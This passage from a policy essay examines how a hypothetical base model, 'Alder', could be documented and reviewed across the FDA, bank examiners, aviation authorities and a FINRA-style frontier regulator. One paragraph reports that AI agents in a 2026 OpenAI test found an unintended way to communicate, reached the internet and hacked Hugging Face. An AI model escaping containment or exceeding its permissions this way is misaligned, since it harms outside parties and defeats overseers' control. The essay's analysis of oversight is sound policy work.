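- the uses it supports, its limitations and the ways it is known to fail, especially in health care
- results on medical benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- its safeguards
- the developer's commitments to give notice of updates
- whether audit logs are available.

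Covington notes that developers could submit model cards, the descriptions that many already publish. That would save work, but a reviewer would learn nothing new from a file containing only published material.

The file would not authorise Alder for any medical use. The app firm would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective, with its particular users and settings. For example, the file might show that Alder recognises 98 percent of heart attacks in written case descriptions. But if the app firm has instructed Alder to keep its answers short, the app may ask fewer follow-up questions and miss more heart attacks, which only a test of the app would reveal.

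A shared file would save work when several firms build on the same model. If ten device makers use Alder, FDA reviewers could read one full account of its training instead of ten partial ones, and would be more likely to treat the ten applications consistently.

However, a file that only the reviewer can read does not help the app firm. Suppose Alder sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms in long conversations, and the developer discloses this only in the confidential file. The app firm could spend a year testing short conversations and learn of the problem only when the FDA asks why it left out long ones. It would be better to divide the file in two. Every customer could read about the known failures and the update policy, while only regulators could see the architecture and training data details.

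Comparing Alder to a capsule also understates its role, because a capsule carries the drug but usually does little to treat the patient, whereas Alder would perform most of the app's functions. The FDA is warier of master files for something so central. Under a 2024 rule, the maker of a biological product generally can't rely on another firm's master file for the active substance, because the agency expects the maker to know and control how that substance is produced. The app firm has no such knowledge of Alder. The FDA's proposal is more lenient towards device makers, which makes their tests of the finished product more important.

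### What the comments show

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported responses from patients, health care providers and device companies.

A master file would only partly satisfy the hospital and doctor groups that, as Vaidya reported, want technology companies to be responsible for these devices. It would bring the base model's developer into the review, but the device's maker would still be legally responsible for it. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk.

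**Device makers.** In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in use, device companies asked the FDA to work within its existing frameworks instead of adding requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. A voluntary file in an existing programme should therefore suit them. In interviews with MedTech Dive, the head of UpDoc praised the discussion paper, while the head of Aidoc, which makes software for reading scans, considered guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies are staying with functions that the FDA doesn't regulate until it clarifies what it will require. Some of them might apply if there were a good file on Alder, although one firm would still have to be the first to rely on it.

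The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that its comments drew on feedback from base model developers, device makers and health systems. It therefore speaks for companies that want to keep information secret as well as those that need that information. The Chamber asked the FDA to work with industry and standards bodies on how to evaluate devices. If the same approach applied to master files, developers would help choose the tests whose results they report. That could make the results easier to compare, but it would also give developers some influence over which weaknesses the tests reveal.

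Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A master file would not provide that oversight, because the FDA would normally read it only when reviewing a device application. It would therefore not help someone who describes chest pain to an ordinary chatbot.

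### One file for four kinds of regulator

The same information could be useful outside medicine. The table compares how useful five possible items in a file on Alder would be to a device reviewer, a bank examiner, an aviation authority and a regulator of frontier models.

| Item | Device reviewer | Bank examiner | Aviation authority | Frontier regulator | What each product still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
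| Training data sources | Shows whether Alder has seen the test cases | Shows which past loans make a fair test | Too general for EASA's method | Shows whether dangerous material was left in | Data that represent the product's own users |
| Version policy | Useful | Useful | Useful, though an aircraft needs a frozen copy | Useful | New tests after a change |
| Capability tests | Medical results only | Results on reading documents, if any | Little use | Central | Tests of the finished product |
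| Known failures | Guide to testing | Guide to testing | Guide to testing, or a reason to exclude a use | Useful, especially on safeguards | The failure rate in actual use |
| Security | Partly useful | Useful | Partly useful | Central | Security of the firm's own systems |

#### Training data sources

A list of training data sources can show whether a model has already seen the material used to test it. A device reviewer could check whether a public set of medical questions was in Alder's training data. A bank examiner would mainly want to know when the data end, because that determines which old loan applications make a fair test. A frontier regulator would ask whether the developer removed instructions for making dangerous germs from the data.

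EASA would need much more, because a general description written after training can't provide the learning assurance the agency proposes. No list of sources can show that Alder works for a particular clinic's patients or a particular bank's borrowers.

#### Version policy

This is probably the easiest item to share. Suppose Alder's developer marks every response with a version number, gives 90 days' notice before it retires a version, and reports emergency patches within a day. All four regulators could use the same page describing these practices.

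They would use it for different purposes. The device reviewer could judge whether the app firm's change control plan is realistic. The bank examiner could check that the bank's logs include the version number. The frontier regulator would want to know how quickly the developer can withdraw a dangerous version, and might think 90 days is far too long.

The policy would have to cover safeguards as well as the model. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, a medical product built on Fable could have started answering many more questions even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

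#### Capability tests

The frontier regulator would get the most from this item, because it is the one most concerned with dangerous abilities.

Tests of ordinary skills could help the other regulators, mostly by showing where a fault comes from. Suppose the developer reports that Alder misread 100 of 50,000 printed numbers, or 0.2 percent. The bank's customers send photographs of creased payslips, and the bank finds that its agent misreads 3 percent of the numbers. The bank can't use the developer's figure in place of its own. But the gap suggests the extra errors come from the photographs or the bank's software, and the bank could start by asking customers for better photographs.

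#### Known failures

Knowing a model's weaknesses helps a firm decide what to test. Suppose the developer discloses that Alder has trouble with handwritten numbers. A random sample of 1,000 payslips might include only 20 handwritten ones. Even if the agent read all 20 correctly, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate for handwriting would be about 14 percent. A bank that knew of the weakness could collect 300 handwritten payslips, and a perfect result on those would lower the bound to 1 percent. The app firm could do the same with handwritten prescriptions, and an avionics firm might not use Alder for handwriting.

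This item could also help regulators trace faults that appear in several sectors. A wrong dose in a clinic and a wrong income at a bank may both come from the base model's tendency to misread a certain digit. For that to work, the app firm and the bank would have to report errors to the developer, and the developer would have to add them to the file.

#### Security

Every regulator has some interest in how the developer protects Alder. The FDA requires makers of internet-connected devices to list their software components and plan for vulnerabilities. Bank examiners ask how suppliers store customers' records. An aviation authority would worry about tampering with the installed copy, and a frontier regulator about theft of the weights.

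One description could answer part of each question. It would do more harm if leaked than any other item in the file, because it could help a thief. The developer should therefore be able to restrict it to the few officials who need it.

Some evidence can't go in a shared file because Alder's developer doesn't have it. The developer can't know whether patients follow the app's advice, whether the bank gave a refused borrower the true reasons, or whether a pilot would notice a bad recommendation. A shared file could reduce the work of describing the base model, but most of the expensive studies would still be needed.

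### Sharing secrets between agencies

The FDA couldn't freely pass Alder's file to a bank regulator. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the FDA's own statute generally bars it from revealing them outside its department. Federal bank regulators also treat their examination findings as confidential, so an examiner who discovered that Alder misreads payslips couldn't freely add this to a file at the FDA.

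The developer could remove much of the first obstacle by giving the FDA written permission to share the file with named agencies, or by sending each agency its own copy. Separate copies would be simpler legally, but the developer would have to keep them consistent. If it updated only one, two regulators could have different information about the same version of Alder when they examined products built on it.

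In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports on frontier models through an existing platform built for financial regulation. New York is a natural place to start because its financial regulator will receive developers' reports under the RAISE Act.

Narayan is mainly concerned about models that companies use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than public models have. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so a state that receives no report may know nothing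 about it. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2026), New York's and California's laws both cover models that a company uses only internally.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, and that a consensus is emerging that developers should publish safety frameworks. A report written for New York should therefore be useful in the other four states.

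A secure platform would let states exchange the documents, but each state would still need legal permission to share them and assurance that another state's public records law wouldn't expose them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, might also need special access to the platform because it isn't a financial regulator. The proposal is a good way to spread warnings about frontier models, but reports on catastrophic risks would not amount to a shared file for products.

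### Why a developer might not take part

A capsule maker sells to drug companies, so it could lose most of its customers if it refused to submit a master file. Alder's developer may earn only a tiny share of its revenue from medical devices, so it may have little reason to submit one. In a question that Innolitics quotes, the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

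A developer might even see a legal danger in filing, because the FDA's list of contents includes supported uses and medical benchmark results. If the file describes Alder as good at diagnosis, the developer could worry that the FDA will later cite it as evidence of a medical intended use, which would make Alder itself a device. The FDA could remove much of this worry by promising not to use master files as evidence of intended use.

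Developers also have reasons to take part. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer stand out, because device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through review. The extra work may be modest for a developer that already prepares documents for European customers and publishes a safety framework. Large customers could insist on a file in their contracts, though a small app firm probably couldn't.

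State law may offer another incentive. California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. If a federal agency created a standard that included a shared file and met this test, a developer could prepare one set of documents instead of several. The FDA's voluntary medical file probably wouldn't qualify, because it isn't a standard for managing catastrophic risk.

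If developers have no duty or strong incentive to file, those that do may be the ones with the least to hide. A reviewer could reasonably ask more questions about a model with no file, but would not learn much more by asking.

### Keeping the file current

A capsule recipe can stay the same for decades, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. A device review can easily take that long, so a file that was accurate when the app firm applied could describe an outdated version by the time the regulator decides.

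The developer could keep a separate chapter for each version and grant rights of reference to a particular chapter. It would have to maintain each old chapter for as long as any authorised product used that version, and give notice before a change.

Reading files only when an application arrives causes a harder problem. Suppose the developer adds a serious new failure to Alder's file in March, and no new application refers to the file until September. The FDA might not read the warning for six months, while patients keep using apps it has already cleared. Serious failures therefore need a direct alert to the agency and to every firm that relies on the file.

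Even with a shared file, regulators would depend on the developer to report changes honestly and quickly. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies for updates as generative devices evolve. Random checks could help. For example, an outside laboratory could rerun a few of the developer's tests on the current version each month and compare the results with those in the file.

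### A file that looks like approval

Drug ingredient suppliers often advertise that they have a master file with the FDA, which can mislead even when true, because a supplier can submit a file before anyone has judged the ingredient. For ingredients used in generic drugs, the FDA checks whether a file is complete and publishes a list of those that pass. This check saves time later, but it doesn't establish that the ingredient is suitable.

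The risk of misunderstanding is greater for a base model because so many kinds of customers use it. A small bank might read "on file with the FDA" and assume that federal experts had found Alder reliable, even if no reviewer had opened the file or a reviewer had read only the parts that concern a skin cancer app. As a condition of filing, the FDA could bar developers from mentioning the file in advertising. It could also state plainly on each right of reference that it has not approved the model.

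Officials could make a similar mistake. An examiner who knows that the FDA has Alder's file might assume that someone there has checked the security section. Each agency should at least note which version it read, which parts it checked and for what use, so that the next agency can see what nobody has examined.

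## A lead regulator for a frontier model

A shared file could give every regulator the same facts about Alder, but someone still has to judge them. For a combination product, the FDA gives that job to the centre responsible for the product's primary mode of action, the one that contributes most to its benefit. One can try the same test on AI by treating each agency as a centre and each use of a product as a mode of action.

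### The test applied to three products

The clinical advice app is the easy case. Its whole purpose is medical, so the FDA leads and can ask the Federal Trade Commission about the advertising. But the FDA would probably have reviewed the app anyway, and no agency is responsible for examining Alder itself.

Choosing a lead regulator is harder for a consumer assistant. Suppose a user asks whether a new allergy medicine causes drowsiness, whether it's safe to drive home after taking it, and whether to put the $900 clinic bill on a credit card. None of these uses supports the others the way a drug coating supports a stent, so none is primary. Counting conversations to find the most common use doesn't help much either. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites research that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models. The most common one might be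 drafting emails, which no safety agency regulates.

The FDA's first fallback step would give the lead to an agency that already regulates similar products as a whole, but there isn't one. The second would give it to the agency that knows most about the most significant safety questions, which is probably the FDA, since bad medical advice can kill. But the FDA would then lead on credit advice, which it knows almost nothing about. It could split the uses between agencies, as it sometimes does between its centres. That would work for three separate apps, but here the answer about driving depends on the answer about the medicine. NHTSA may also have no authority over the driving answer, because it regulates vehicles and not drivers' decisions.

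The test starts from a product's intended use, and a base model alone has none. The test also ranks benefits, while the main reason to review a base model is its dangers. The first fallback step fails again because no federal agency licenses base models. The second works better. The hardest questions concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, which leads to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). However, CAISI is part of a standards body that does not regulate anyone.

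| Product | Primary use | Agency that regulates similar products | Agency that knows the hardest safety questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical advice app | Medical advice | Not needed | Not needed | The FDA leads |
| Consumer assistant | None | None | Probably the FDA | A lead regulator that lacks expertise in much of the product |
| Base model alone | None | None | Probably CAISI | A lead regulator with no power to decide |

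### One reviewer for the base model

Dividing the work between the base model and the deployed systems could fix the test. One body would review the base model, Alder. The FDA, the bank regulators and NHTSA would remain responsible for products in their own fields and consult that body about Alder, much as the FDA's drug centre consults its device centre.

Some of the reviewer's decisions would have to bind the other agencies. A workable division might be:

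- **Facts about the model.** The reviewer establishes which version is running, what tests it has had and how it is known to fail. Other agencies accept these facts unless they have evidence against them, which they send to the reviewer.
- **Release and withdrawal.** The reviewer decides whether a version is too dangerous to offer, and its decision binds everyone. Unless the danger is urgent, it first consults the regulators of hospitals, banks and other users.
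- **Products.** The sector regulator decides whether a product is good enough. It can reject the reviewer's advice, but has to publish its reasons.

Suppose the reviewer orders an old version of Alder off the market within two days, while the FDA wants 60 days so that hospitals can retest their products. No official below the president has authority over both agencies. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could therefore settle a dispute between the reviewer and the FDA or the OCC, but perhaps not one between the reviewer and the Federal Reserve.

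A White House decision would be quick, but it could depend on politics as much as on evidence. A default set in law would be better. For example, the order could take effect on time for the general public, while hospitals kept the old version under supervision for 30 days and a court heard any appeal.

### Why one agency can't accept another's lower standard

By law, the FDA can approve a high-risk device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A base-model reviewer would probably apply a very different test. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, a draft bill from Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Alder could easily pass that test and still give one patient in a thousand the wrong dose. If the FDA approved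 an app because Alder had passed, a court could overturn the approval because the FDA would not have made the finding its statute requires.

Courts have also limited how far an agency can delegate its decisions. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not let state commissions make a decision Congress had assigned to it, unless Congress allowed it to. The court accepted that an agency may get facts and advice from outsiders. The same reasoning probably applies between federal agencies, so the FDA could use the reviewer's test results as long as it decided for itself whether they were good enough.

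A stricter standard causes no such problem if both agencies are asking the same question. If the reviewer had good evidence that Alder misreads fewer than one printed number in 10,000, and the FDA required only that it misread fewer than one in 1,000, the FDA could rely on that evidence for printed numbers. A president who controls both agencies can't remove the difference between their standards, because Congress put those standards in statutes.

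### Agreement, joint rules or a new statute

| Route | How long it might take | Whom it binds | What it could do about Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between agencies | Months, as with cultured meat | The agencies, loosely | Set up consultations, shared version numbers and alerts |
| Joint rules | About two years, as with mixed swaps | Firms that the agencies already regulate | Require device makers and banks to keep matching records of the version they use |
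| New statute | Impossible to predict | Agencies, developers and other firms | Create the reviewer, give it power over developers and let agencies share secrets |

Agencies could sign an agreement now, and it would be worth having even if Congress later passed a law. But the agreement could not make Alder's developer hand over anything. Joint rules have more force, but they can't bind the developer unless at least one agency already has the power to regulate it. Only a statute could create the full arrangement.

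*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from firms that follow the resulting standards. That would give a reviewer some leverage, though a developer could refuse and give up its government sales.

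### The plan for a FINRA-style watchdog

FINRA, which regulates brokers, is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how Google's version would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to offer a model in the United States.

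Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal republished as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said it was still unclear what tests the plan would require, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do.

Thomas's design fills in many of these details:

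- **Members.** Every US developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency could change the threshold, but the industry could not.
- **Board.** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
- **Rules.** The supervising agency would have to approve each rule, because constitutional doctrine stops a private body from making binding rules alone. If the body failed to act on a problem, the agency could write the rule itself.
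- **Penalties.** A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.
- **Money.** Companies that supply computing power would pay a charge, so that no single developer could threaten the budget. Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress doesn't let agencies pay civil servants.

Thomas would make an expanded CAISI the supervisor. The SEC has the most experience with self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for classified work needed for cyber and biological tests.

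A body like this could serve as the base-model reviewer. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that the body should cover only frontier developers, not firms that use someone else's model, which fits the proposed division well. Thomas also wants the body to coordinate with other agencies, but does not explain how a device reviewer or bank examiner would get its findings.

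Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details. A bank examiner might need something in between, since a public rating would contain too little detail about how Alder misreads documents. The body could add a level for other regulators.

They also advise keeping AI companies' money away from whoever defines "safe" and tying those companies' funding commitments to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test of one version.

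### Objections to the plan

The most obvious danger is that the companies will control their own regulator. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to the *Washington Examiner* article, while a frontier body might start with a handful. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the businesses that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

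Two writers at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, want the government to keep the main role. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but says they should never be all of it. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

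Writers at the Brookings Institution have similar concerns. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* seeks to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) calls for rules that are international in scope and represent civil society and the people AI affects. It favors neither industry-led self-regulation nor strict premarket approval.

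Others worry that the government will take over. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually gained control of the private bodies it supervised, though Cato considers some of that change justified. Gadinis thinks any federal AI regulator would be vulnerable, because the president could fire the official in charge. He proposes that an independent board write standards and that auditors check whether developers follow them, as in accounting.

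International accounting standards are an encouraging precedent, since more than 140 jurisdictions now require them. But the accounting profession set up the original standard-setting body in 1973, and that body became independent of the industry only in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognise its rules. AI testing is also less mature. In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessors don't exist yet.

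Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree on when to release products may be colluding. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust law as the main legal limit on private governance of AI, and Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety work from it.

These objections are strongest if the new body replaces other regulators. Under the division described above, a reviewer too close to the industry might let a dangerous model through, which would be serious. But it could not approve a medical app or excuse a bank from giving true reasons for refusing a loan.

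### Amodei's outline and the position in December 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess their models' risks.
2. Developers must accept testing and audits.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
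4. Speed limits prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.
5. Government and industry control the pace of frontier development.

Amodei does not want a halt to AI development, and describes steps that Anthropic has already taken towards these principles.

All five concern frontier developers, so the outline could support a base-model reviewer, but it doesn't explain how sector regulators would fit in. An evaluator inside the company might be the first outsider to notice that an update changed how Alder reads numbers. To help patients or borrowers, that person would need permission to warn the FDA and the bank regulators. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let states keep regulating matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as consumer protection.

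None of these plans seems to have become law by early December. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

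A statute is still possible. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Some Republicans are interested too. According to Gadinis, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. But the president could veto a bill, and a law about catastrophic risk might not address sharing evidence with the FDA or bank examiners.

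### Regulating how firms manage risk

Coglianese and Crum doubt that any single regulator will be enough for technology with so many uses. They prefer *management-based regulation*, in which a firm must write, follow and update a plan for finding and controlling risks. Officials or outside auditors check the plan and how the firm carries it out.

They argue mainly from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Detailed design rules would require the regulator to foresee how people will use a model. Performance standards work only for problems that someone can define and measure. Disclosure helps only if readers understand it, and companies may improve their scores without reducing the risk. Legal liability applies only after the harm, and it may be hard to tell whether the developer, the firm that adapted the model or the user was responsible. A developer is better placed than the government to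 keep looking for new problems.

For Alder, the plan could require the developer to collect reports of misread numbers from all its customers, investigate them and warn everyone affected. That would deal with shared faults more directly than three separate product reviews. But a developer can follow a sensible plan and still have a model that makes too many mistakes, so the FDA would still need to know how often the clinical app gives a wrong dose.

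Coglianese and Crum partly allow for this, since they think performance standards may work when a firm uses a general-purpose model for a narrow task, such as giving medical advice from a patient's information. Their argument is a good reason not to expect one regulator to do everything, but it is compatible with having one body audit how Alder's developer manages risk while the FDA tests the app. They also warn that firms may relax if regulators stop paying attention, so the auditors would need money and skilled staff.

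AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by studying drug regulation. It finds that FDA-style review works best for finished applications, because a regulator can test whether they are safe and useful. Reviewing a base model this way may be intractable, since nobody can list every possible harm in advance. The institute suggests that the regulation of systemic risk in finance may be a better guide for base models. It takes no position on whether to create a new AI agency, but considers documentation of base models and their training data essential for judging applications.

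The study also attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over which drugs reach the market. Once a drug is on sale, the agency's power drops significantly. A base-model reviewer that could only publish findings might therefore have little influence unless the FDA or another sector regulator used those findings to refuse a product.

The AI Now Institute also stresses that the FDA evaluates whether a drug works as well as whether it is dangerous. The FINRA-style plans mostly address danger.

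Funding can also weaken an independent reviewer. Drug companies' fees help pay for FDA reviews, and the agency must regularly present its budget to them, which the institute thinks gives the companies leverage. Thomas's charge on computing suppliers would only partly avoid this, because some suppliers, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

### Firms that look for the weakest reviewer

If a company can choose its regulator, it may choose a lenient one. In 2007 Countrywide, then a leading US mortgage lender, changed its bank's legal status to move its oversight from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which critics considered more lenient. Countrywide was in serious financial trouble within a year, and Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in its 2010 financial reforms.

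A primary-use test for AI would invite the same behaviour. The developer of a consumer assistant could avoid the FDA by describing it as a shopping tool that sometimes answers medical questions. The divided system would give firms less choice of regulator, because every frontier model would go to the same reviewer and a medical product would go to the FDA whatever else it could do.

It wouldn't remove the incentive entirely, because a developer might still keep a model just below the threshold for review. Thomas would let the supervisor designate developers case by case if they were plainly trying to evade the rules. If developers also hired their own evaluators, as Anthropic's June framework proposes, they might prefer lenient ones. The reviewer could assign the evaluators instead, or at least check a sample of their work.

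### One reviewer's mistakes

The other objection is that a single reviewer's mistake would affect every product built on the model. This is a real risk, but the alternative is a system in which nobody reviews the base model for all its users.

Suppose a fault in Alder affects the clinical app, the loan agent and the driving software. Assume that a base-model reviewer would catch 90 percent of such faults and each sector regulator 40 percent, that their errors are independent, and that any agency that finds a fault warns the others.

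| Who looks for the fault | Share of faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| The three sector regulators | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% |
| The base-model reviewer | 10% |
| All four | 0.1 × 0.216 = about 2.2% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a central reviewer should add to the sector regulators' checks rather than replace them. If the regulators trusted the reviewer enough to stop checking for themselves, the share of problems missed would rise from about 2 percent to 10 percent. The regulators would therefore need to keep testing products with their own methods, even when the reviewer had found nothing wrong.

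A reviewer can also mistakenly withdraw a safe version of Alder, and clinics, banks and carmakers could then all lose the model on the same day. Independent tests by other agencies would not prevent that, because the withdrawal would bind those agencies too. The reviewer would need a published standard for withdrawals and a fast appeals process, and firms that provide essential services would need a tested replacement for Alder.
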